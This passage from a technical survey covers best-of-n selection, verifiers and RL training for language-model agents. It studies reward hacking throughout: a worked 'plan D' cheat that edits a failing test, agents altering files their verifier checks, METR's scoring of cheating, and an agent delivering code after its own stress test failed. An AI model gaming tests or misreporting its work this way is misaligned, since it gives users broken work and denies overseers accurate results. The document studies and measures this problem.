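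Sun and colleagues traced the causes of all six failures. In two tasks, the system checked against files the agent had altered and verified a failed run. In two others, it read a requirement too literally and refuted the only passing run. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks, one of which needed a separate image model.

Direct checks can also find faults that a benchmark's tests miss. One task asked for a fast program to compute a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector. A candidate passed the official tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the candidate's answer broke the task's stated condition. One entry of the matrix was about −5.4 × 10²³, so rounding erased a small but necessary difference. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning a solution that earns the score without doing the task. It looks more like an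 ordinary numerical bug, although the agent delivered the code even after its own later stress test had also reported a failure.

The same system can also check claims while an agent is still working and give it counterexamples. With these checks, gpt-5.6-luna solved 73 of 87 tasks on Terminal-Bench, up from 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks, up from 37. Each version ran only once per task. The checks made runs about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not compare the system with an agent that used the same amount of computation to make more attempts.

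### Multi-Sequence Verifiers: judging candidates together

Most reward models score each candidate separately, so their scores don't reflect whether the candidates agree. Majority voting uses only this agreement. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, combine evidence from each candidate with evidence from agreement among them.

One scorer is a small network that reads the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally for each token. It processes the hidden states for the final answers of all $N$ candidates together. Some of its connections link every answer to every other, some stay within one candidate, and others link only equivalent answers. The network also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer, and it outputs a probability that each answer is correct. It trains on maths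 problems with known answers, so it can learn when agreement is misleading.

Scoring 16 candidates takes about 0.006 seconds, while asking a language model to read them all and select the best takes about 130 seconds. On hard maths problems, Kim and colleagues report up to 6% better accuracy than strong baselines, including a reward model with 7 billion parameters, when choosing among 64 candidates.

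A fast scorer can end generation early. Whenever a candidate's reasoning reaches a marker such as the word "Wait", the scaffold copies the candidate and prompts the copy for an immediate answer. If the scorer estimates that any answer's probability of being correct exceeds a threshold, the scaffold returns that answer and stops all the candidates. This method matched the baselines' accuracy in less than half the time.

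These experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and questions with short answers. The method requires access to the model's hidden states, which users of commercial models don't have. For patches or web actions, someone would first have to define when two candidates are equivalent, as they would for voting.

### When the same model proposes and judges

Many scaffolds use the same model to propose candidates and to score them. Suppose a model misreads a requirement in 20% of tasks and proposes a faulty plan each time. A judge that misreads requirements equally often, but independently, would miss the fault in 4% of tasks, while a judge that misreads the same tasks would miss it in all 20%.

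Language models recognise and favour their own output, according to Panickssery et al. (cited in Sun et al.). This matters less when all the candidates come from the same model, but when they come from different models, the judge could unfairly favour those from its own model.

Li and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about self-judgment. They asked models to mark their own runs as correct or wrong and had GPT-5 mark the same runs. GPT-5 generally did worse, and on search tasks it accepted only about a third of the correct single runs. The researchers suggest that models find their own reasoning easier to assess. But their measure covers only correct runs, so a judge that accepted everything would get a perfect score, and GPT-5 may have done worse only because it was stricter.

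A separate judge can help even if it is weaker than the agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash is older and weaker than GPT-5.5, yet its choices raised GPT-5.5's success on Terminal-Bench by 3.4 points. Self-judgment can also work, as in the table above, where DeepSeek V4 Flash judged its own runs.

Tools can make a model's judgments less dependent on its first answer. Sun and colleagues describe a FrontierMath problem on which two separate runs of gpt-5.6-luna gave the same wrong value, which differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵. Voting between the runs would have kept the wrong value, and an ordinary numerical check could not have detected the error. The verifier, which used the same model, used mathematical analysis to show that the value was wrong, and the agent then corrected its answer.

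## What selection does when the score is wrong

When a scaffold compares more candidates, a faulty scorer has more chances to rate a bad one highest. Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that the true quality of the choice falls. Researchers often call this reward hacking, or cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target.

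### The failing-test example as a curve

By the best-of-n formula for $n$ draws, plan A (repair) wins with probability $0.99^n-0.29^n$ and plan B (rewrite) with probability $0.29^n-0.04^n$. Plans C and D have a true value of 0, so the average true value of the choice is

$$V(n)=0.9\,(0.99^n-0.29^n)+0.8\,(0.29^n-0.04^n).$$

For $n=2$ this gives 0.9 × 0.896 + 0.8 × 0.0825 = 0.87.

| Candidates drawn | Chance of D | Average test score | Average true value |
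|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The second draw reduces the chance of ending up with B or C from 29% to 8.4%, which raises the average true value by 0.051. It also makes D one percentage point more likely, which lowers the average by 0.009. The third draw adds only 0.007 by avoiding B and C, and the added chance of D again lowers the average by about 0.009. Later draws add almost nothing in this way, but each still makes D more likely. If the scorer gave every plan its true value, the average would rise to 0.89 with two candidates and then stay close to 0.90.

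The average test score rises throughout, so a developer who looked only at the scores would see no sign of a problem.

Evaluators of real agents also have to decide how to score a cheat like D. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published estimates of the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, but considered neither figure robust.

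### How rare plans and scorer error limit selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive how much selection can lose to an imperfect scorer. Let $\pi$ be the proposal distribution, $\hat r(y)$ the score of plan $y$ and $r^*(y)$ its true value. They measure the scorer's error on ordinary draws from the model:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\big].$$

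In the failing-test example the score is exactly right on 99% of draws and wrong by 1 on the rest, so $\varepsilon^2=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

The second quantity compares the model with a target distribution $\pi^*$, which describes the choices one would like the agent to make:

$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

If the target is always to choose one particular plan, and the model generates that plan with probability $p$, then $C=1/p$. It is 1.4 for A and would be 100 for an excellent plan that the model generates 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues call $C$ a coverage coefficient, but unlike coverage in the sense of pass@k, it doesn't depend on the number of draws, and a high value means that the model rarely generates the desired plans.

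For true values between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks because the scaffold becomes more likely to draw a plan as good as the target, while the second term grows. A plan is at most $n$ times as likely to win best-of-n as to be drawn in a single sample, so the average squared error among winners is at most $n\varepsilon^2$ and the average error is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. For $n=10$ in the example, this limit is 0.32, and the average score exceeds the average true value by 0.10.

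Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss from best-of-n grows roughly as $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, so this growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. Even with the best $n$, the loss can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are 0.046 and 0.01 before constant factors. Best-of-n comes close to the best possible result if $n$ is well chosen and no plan is much more likely under the target than under the model.

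For any sufficiently large $C$, every selection method loses at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ on some problems. A scorer with a small average error can still make large errors on plans that the model seldom generates. If the good plan is equally rare, the scores aren't a reliable way to tell it from a bad one.

### Pessimistic sampling

In best-of-n, the single number $n$ determines both how many plans the scaffold sees and how strongly it trusts the score. The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two with a second setting, $\beta$. It aims to choose each plan with probability

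$$\pi_\beta(y)=\pi(y)\,\max\left\{0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The scaffold works as follows:

1. It draws $n$ candidates, scores them and uses the scores to estimate $\lambda$.
2. It goes through a further set of candidates one at a time. It accepts each with a probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds $\lambda$, scaled so that a candidate with the highest possible score is always accepted.
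3. It returns the first accepted candidate. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw without checking the score.

With $\beta=0.08$ in the failing-test example, $\lambda$ is 0.79. The scaffold always accepts D when it comes up, accepts A 52% of the time and B 4% of the time, and never accepts C. Because A comes up 70 times as often as D, the scaffold usually accepts A before D comes up. It chooses A in 94.8% of cases and B and D in 2.6% each, for an average true value of 0.87. A larger $n$ makes the estimate of $\lambda$ more precise but doesn't make D more likely.

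The method's loss is proportional to $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, the best that any method can guarantee, when $\beta$ is $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ (again ignoring constant factors), or about 0.08 here. A developer normally knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$, so they have to find $\beta$ by testing.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on maths and science questions. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with a single draw, for Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Best-of-n used 8,192 candidates, and the pessimistic method used the best $\beta$ they found.

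| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The pessimistic method clearly helped with the weakest scorer and made little difference with the better ones. Many of the differences across Huang and colleagues' tests weren't statistically significant. They suspect this is because answers were either right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as the pessimistic method.

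### One turning point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction. When every bidder estimates what an item is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it, an effect known as the winner's curse. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many candidates is likely to be one that the scorer overrates.

When no two plans have the same score, the average true value under best-of-n has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem establishing this is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for steady improvement, so it doesn't show that more candidates must eventually do harm. It does make the best $n$ easier to find, because a developer who has found a peak doesn't need to look for another.

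Their method for finding it, HedgeTune, needs a sample of candidates with both scores and true values. It converts each score to a rank $u$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

In the failing-test example, the solution is about 2.3, which rounds to the peak at two candidates. The true values could come from a more expensive judge that is used only once, to set $n$. But if the sample contained no D, HedgeTune would not limit the number of candidates.

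To test this, Khalaf and colleagues used a small language model's responses to 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses per prompt. An established reward model supplied the "true" values, and much smaller reward models trained on its preferences scored the responses. In some versions, they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Some of the scorers produced the rise and fall, and stopping at the right $n$ avoided the fall. Other scorers' ratings conflicted with the true values so consistently that the best policy was not to select at all. Since the "true" values also came from a model, the experiment measures how far two reward models diverge, which may differ from how far either diverges from human judgment.

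### The rise and fall on GSM8K

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline by checking whether the selected answers were correct. They drew up to 512 candidates per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used the OASST reward model to select one. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell much more steeply, from 17.3% to 1.7%.

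Their remedy penalises candidates that look unfamiliar. They train a small network on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. The network predicts these well for typical responses and badly for unusual ones, so its prediction error $\alpha(y)$ serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The scaffold then chooses the candidate with the highest

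$$\hat r(y)-\lambda\,\alpha(y),$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty.

| Benchmark | Score only: peak, then at 512 | Score and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The network was trained only on GSM8K questions, but the penalty also helped on the other two sets. On those sets, the scaffold did best when it chose the most familiar response without using the reward model. Much of the improvement there therefore comes from no longer relying on a bad reward model.

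Some of the gain may also come from formatting, since the prompt required the final number in a particular form. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 candidates was a long, wrong answer that did not use this form, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The benefit could be smaller for an agent whose scaffold already rejects malformed output.

The network also has to be fairly weak. Larger versions predicted the features more accurately but selected worse answers, because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. Predicting the output of a random network instead, a standard technique for detecting novelty, helped much less.

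Yu and colleagues criticise the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues as too conservative because it limits all departures from the model's usual output, even those the scorer is likely to judge correctly. Their own penalty depends on each response, but it can fail in a similar way. It would lower the score of an unusual but excellent repair and miss a cheat that the model writes routinely.

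### Robots with a faulty simulator

Unlike a wrong answer to a maths question, a wrongly selected robot action can cause physical harm. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies selection in simulated robot tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching obstacles or a person's hand. The robot's model generates short sequences of movements from camera images and an instruction. At each decision, the scaffold draws up to 75 sequences, and a scorer uses a physics simulator to predict the next five control steps of each. The score weights safety and progress equally.

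One experiment tested three errors in the scorer's simulator while leaving the robot's actual environment unchanged. One error added random noise of about 10 cm to predicted object positions. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. Each setting covered 60 task cases, run ten times each.

| Scorer and number of candidates | Safe completion | Runs with a safety violation |
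|---|---|---|
| No selection, one candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Faulty scorers (average of three), 75 candidates | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Accurate simulator, 75 candidates | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selection with a faulty scorer still helped slightly, but most of the safety benefit disappeared. In some groups of tasks, adding candidates made results worse. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion in the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a banana-placing task where the simulated arm responded too weakly, violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect strongly, and the banana figures come from only ten runs per setting.

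A safety filter that relies on the scorer's predictions can't remove unsafe actions that the scorer wrongly predicts to be safe. One test used a rule that considers only candidates the scorer predicts to be safe and picks the one that makes the most progress. On saved decisions from the version with noisy positions, the rule chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when given the first five candidates and in 161 when given all 75. The larger set contained more actions that looked safe and effective in the faulty simulation but weren't safe in reality.

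### Soft best-of-n

One way to reduce the scorer's influence is to choose at random while favouring high scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines a rule that draws $n$ candidates and picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\hat r(y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\hat r(y_j)/\tau}}.$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. At very high temperatures the scores no longer matter, so the choice is equivalent to a single draw from the model.

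Suppose the pool in the failing-test example contains one copy each of A, B and D. At $\tau=0.2$, the rule picks D 51% of the time. With 100 candidates in the usual proportions, including 70 copies of A and one of D, it picks D only 1.9% of the time. The many acceptable candidates make D less likely to be picked, so the protection is weak when the pool is small or the cheat is common.

As $n$ grows, the choice approaches the reweighted distribution

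$$\pi_\tau(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\tau},$$

which gives the highest average score for its KL divergence from the model. With scores between 0 and 1, the remaining KL divergence is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\tau))/n$. That is about 37/$n$ nats at $\tau=0.2$ but 5,500/$n$ at $\tau=0.1$, so a sharper choice may need far more candidates to reach its target.

Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection on the robot tasks with 75 candidates. After adjusting for how much the scores varied, they set the inverse temperature, which controls how sharp the choice is, to 0.5, 2, 8 or 16. For each error, the table compares choosing the highest score with a soft-selection setting that did better.

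| Error in the simulator | Highest score: safe completion, violations | Soft selection | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% | 8 |
| Noisy positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% | 2 |

No single sharpness setting was best on both measures for every scorer error. A developer would therefore need to know what was wrong with the scorer to choose a setting, and might then be able to fix the scorer instead.

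Two of the soft results are above the 49.8% that the accurate simulator reached when the top-scoring action was always chosen. The differences could be due to chance. They could also arise because the accurate simulator looks only five steps ahead, so its top-scoring action may be a poor one for the whole task.

Changing the weights on safety and progress was no more reliable. It raised safe completion in the tasks near people but made results worse overall when the simulated arm responded too weakly.

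### QAlign: revising one candidate repeatedly

Soft best-of-n can reweight only the candidates it has drawn. QAlign, which Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, propose, aims at the same reweighted distribution but builds each candidate from the previous one:

1. The scaffold starts with one response from the model.
2. It picks a random position in the response, keeps the text before that position and has the model write a new ending.
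3. It accepts the new response $y'$ in place of the old one $y$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\;e^{(\hat r(y')-\hat r(y))/\beta}\,\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\},$$
where $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. It repeats the last two steps many times and takes a vote over the responses it held along the way. For open-ended text, it picks the response most similar to the others.

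The length ratio corrects for choosing the position at random. This procedure is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose probabilities are known only up to a common factor.

Suppose that in the failing-test example each revision starts from the first token, all plans have the same length, and $\beta=0.2$. The scaffold always accepts D when the model proposes it, but most later proposals are A, and the scaffold accepts those 61% of the time. It therefore leaves D after about two steps on average and holds D in 1.9% of steps, and A wins the vote.

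As QAlign takes more steps, its output gets closer to a fixed distribution, whereas best-of-n keeps moving towards the highest scores as it draws more candidates. The difference showed up on GSM8K math problems, with a reward model trained for such problems. Best-of-n's error rate was lower at first, but it eventually rose, while QAlign's kept falling.

Faria and Smith also tested a general-purpose reward model with an 8-billion-parameter language model on five sets of questions and instructions. With 1,024 samples, average accuracy was 53.5% for best-of-n, 62.3% for majority voting and 67.1% for QAlign. Choosing the answer the reward model scored highest was therefore less accurate than choosing the most common answer, which requires no scorer. QAlign's lead of 4.8 points over voting is the fairest measure of what it gains from the scores.

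The method is slower than best-of-n because each revision needs the previous one, while best-of-n can draw all its candidates at once. It also suits text better than actions, because a scaffold can freely rewrite the second half of a plan, but must restore the environment to its state at the halfway point before revising the second half of a run.

### Majority-of-the-Bests

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Majority of the Bests* that the winner of best-of-n is random. They estimated how often a best-of-64 choice would be right on each of 500 maths problems, and on about 175 the chance was between 10% and 90%. If the right answer wins more often than any other, a scaffold could find it by repeating best-of-n many times and taking the most common winner.

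Repeating it with new candidates would be expensive, so the scaffold reuses the ones it has:

1. It draws $N$ candidates and scores them once.
2. It forms thousands of random groups of $m$ candidates, in which the same candidate can appear more than once.
3. It takes the highest-scoring candidate from each group and returns the most frequent answer among these winners.

The groups have to be much smaller than the pool. If $m=N$, the highest-scoring candidate appears in about 63% of groups and wins every group it appears in, so the method returns the same answer as best-of-n.

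With 100 candidates from the failing-test example and groups of 10, D wins the vote only if the model generated it at least seven times, which happens in fewer than one case in 10,000. With groups of 69 or more, D would typically win most groups, so a bad choice of $m$ can bring the problem back.

Rakhsha and colleagues report that their method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model. It works only when the scaffold can tell which answers are equivalent and the right answer is the most likely winner of best-of-n. Unlike an ordinary majority vote, it can choose an answer that only a minority of candidates give, provided the scorer favours it. With groups of 10, an answer that outscores all the others needs to make up about 7% of the candidates to be chosen.

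### The price of caution

These rules make D less likely to be chosen because it is rare, and they have the same effect on good plans that are equally rare. If D were an excellent repair with a true value of 1.0 but had the same probability and test score, every rule would choose it exactly as often.

| Selection rule | Chance of D | Average true value if D is a cheat | Average true value if D is an excellent repair |
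|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 1% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Best of 100 | 63.4% | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Soft best-of-n, $\tau=0.2$, very many candidates | 1.9% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Pessimistic sampling, $\beta=0.08$ | 2.6% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Best of 100, with a penalty of 0.2 on D | Almost 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| QAlign, $\beta=0.2$, vote over a long run | Almost 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Majority-of-the-Bests, 100 candidates in groups of 10 | Under 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

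The example favours caution because the common plan, A, is already nearly as good as the best one. If A had a true value of 0.2, choosing it over D would gain much less when D is a cheat and lose much more when D is an excellent repair. The scaffold needs new evidence about D, such as a run of the original test, to tell the two cases apart.

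## Training the model on the results of search and reward

Selection can also happen during training, before the agent runs. Developers train the model to produce in one sample the kind of action that a scaffold would otherwise have to find among many. This makes the model more likely to propose actions like those that scored highly in training.

### Imitating best-of-n in a single sample

Best-of-n with 100 candidates needs 100 samples for every choice. To avoid this cost, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, train a model $\pi_\theta$ to match $\pi_n$, the distribution of best-of-n winners. Training maximises

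$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_n)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_n(y)\big]+H(\pi_\theta).$$

The first term is high when the model writes replies that best-of-n would often choose. The second is the model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many replies. This term keeps the model from always writing the reply that best-of-n is most likely to choose. The sum reaches its maximum of 0 only when the model's distribution is identical to that of best-of-n.

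Amini and colleagues tested this on a small model that continues film reviews, using a classifier to score how positive the text is. Among the trained models, theirs produced half of the best trade-offs between a high score and a small KL divergence from the original model. Best-of-n itself still did better than any trained model, so their model imitated it closely but not exactly.

A simpler method is to fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring sample from each group. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, this would work with unlimited data but gives only marginal improvements in practice. BoNBoN therefore also uses the lowest-scoring sample. An exact imitation of best-of-n would increase the log of the probability ratio between the best and worst samples by an average of $(n-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}\right)$, or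 about 18 nats for $n=8$. The training target is this increase, which keeps the model from separating good and bad samples further than best-of-n would.

In the failing-test example, a model that perfectly imitates best-of-100 selection by test score proposes plan D, which alters the test, in 63.4% of single samples. If the scaffold also applies best-of-n, the two sample counts multiply, so best-of-3 from this model gives the same result as best-of-300 from the original one.

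| Candidates the scaffold draws | D chosen: original model | Trained to imitate best-of-10 | Trained to imitate best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 26.0% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |

A small number of samples therefore no longer means weak selection. The limit $1-(1-p)^n$ still holds after training, but $p$ has risen from 1% to 63.4%, so a developer who chose $n$ using the old $p$ has to measure $p$ again.

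### Training the scorer on values from tree search

Training can also improve the scorer and leave the proposing model unchanged. Mendes and Ritter do this with a method they call self-taught lookahead:

1. The scaffold runs a tree search on training tasks. At each state $s$ the model proposes actions, the environment returns the state $T(s,a)$ that each action leads to, and the current scorer $V$ rates these new states.
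2. The scaffold gives $s$ a new target value, $\gamma\max_a V(T(s,a))$, where $\gamma$ is a discount for looking one step ahead.
3. It writes a training text that contains the best action, the resulting state, the scorer's reasons for its rating and the target value.
4. Fine-tuning on these texts produces the next scorer.

The trained scorer writes out a likely next action and its outcome before it gives a value. It does one step of search in text, without executing any action.

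Mendes and Ritter tested the method on 500 tasks from WebShop, the simulated online shop. At each step the scaffold ran the proposed action with the highest rating.

| Scorer | Success with GPT-3.5 as proposer | Success with GPT-4o as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 26.4% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 40.8% |

Training used only 50 tasks and about 1,500 examples, yet the small scorer came close to GPT-4o. A second round didn't help. Mendes and Ritter attribute this to the difficulty of predicting more than one step ahead on a website. For comparison, they list AgentQ, which trains the proposing model on search trees and reached 50.5%, but also learns from the shop's true rewards.

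Self-taught lookahead trains the scorer on its own ratings of later states, so it needs no true rewards but can't correct mistakes in those ratings. Suppose the scorer gives the top rating to any state in which the test passes. One round of training passes this value back to the state just before, in which the agent has opened the test file for editing. The scorer then rates the first step of D highly, as well as the last.

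### Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards

For maths and programming, a program can often check the result. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program compares each answer with the known solution, or runs unit tests on it, and returns a reward of 1 or 0.
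3. Training makes answers that did better than the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
4. The updated model writes the next group.

Some developers add a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Fully successful training then produces the same reweighted distribution that soft best-of-n approaches as n grows, with $\beta$ in place of the temperature $\tau$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under strong assumptions about the text, that this distribution and best-of-n become equivalent in the limit. In its simulations with over 1,000 possible outputs, the two distributions were almost identical when both had moved equally far from the original. In the failing-test example, fully successful training gives D a probability of 1.9% with $\beta=0.2$, 9% with $\beta=0.05$, 68% with $\beta=0.02$, and 100% with no penalty.

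Real training may not get that far, because the model learns only from answers it writes, and a group of eight answers contains D only 7.7% of the time. In a simplified version of the algorithm, each plan has one adjustable weight $w$, and its probability is proportional to $e^w$. The average update to a plan's weight is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward. The average reward starts at 0.84, so A's update is 0.70 × 0.06 = 0.042 and D's is 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016. D becomes rarer at first even though it has the highest reward, and its probability starts to rise relative to A's only when B and C have almost disappeared. An excellent plan with the same probability and reward as D would also become rarer at first.

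### The pass@k dispute

According to *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether this training gives models new solutions or only makes existing ones more frequent.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known sceptical study, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one sample, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at $k=128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

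With so many samples, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. The starting model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. It also assigned a high average probability per token to the trained model's answers, but this test used only two problems.

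Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same performance without training. They sampled whole answers $y$ in proportion to $p(y)^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is the starting model's probability and $\alpha=4$. The procedure resembles QAlign, but it accepts or rejects each change based on the model's own probabilities instead of a reward.

Sampling at a low temperature isn't equivalent to raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power. Suppose a model has four possible answers. One starts with X and has probability 0.4, and three start with Y and have probability 0.2 each. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.16 for X and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for Y, so X is more likely. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first token, 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Y, which makes Y more than twice as likely as X (0.36 to 0.16).

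| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one answer | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low-temperature sampling alone produces about two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500. Karan and Du's method recovers most of the rest and keeps more variety than GRPO across repeated samples, but it uses about nine times as many tokens. The method's largest advantage over GRPO is less informative because it comes from a model whose programming score fell from 21.3% to 13.4% after GRPO.

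The two methods can have similar accuracy but favour different plans. In the failing-test example, raising the original probabilities to the fourth power leaves D with a chance of about one in 24 million, while training on the test score without a penalty would eventually make D certain. On a maths problem, the likely answers are often also the ones that earn the reward, but this no longer holds when an agent can cheat on its test.

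### Replies from longer and more selective training

The effect of training on coverage seems to depend on how long training lasts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks. Coverage with the largest number of samples dropped sharply for the first 160 steps, then rose slowly along with pass@1. An experiment that stopped by step 160 would have shown only the drop.

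*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. After training appeared to have levelled off, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper also examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but these problems were not very hard, since it solved them in 23.5% of single attempts.

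Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that coverage usually falls but dispute Yue and colleagues' conclusion. If one of the eight answers in a training group is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 samples would almost certainly include a correct answer. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the answers the model already favours. The resulting losses can hide gains on unsolved problems when results are averaged.

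During training, the model began to solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 samples, but it stopped solving a larger number that the starting model could solve. The starting model may already have been able to solve the newly solved problems, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. A second experiment gives more convincing evidence of new solutions. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two hard benchmarks.

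They then built a training method that gives most weight to problems with no correct answer in the group.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500: pass@1, pass@256 | AIME 2025: pass@1, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5%, 96.2% | 7.4%, 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5%, 93.0% | 10.8%, 46.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 75.6%, 96.6% | 9.9%, 63.3% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain there amounts to three problems. On MATH-500, a scaffold that drew 256 answers and chose among them with a perfect scorer could gain 31.7 points before training, but only 15.5 after GRPO.

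*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that researchers report which problems a model can no longer solve after training, as well as its final score. Its own experiments cover one model family and two maths benchmarks. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from small models and short answers, so it may not apply to the largest current systems, which are trained for much longer.

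### Many small changes over a long run

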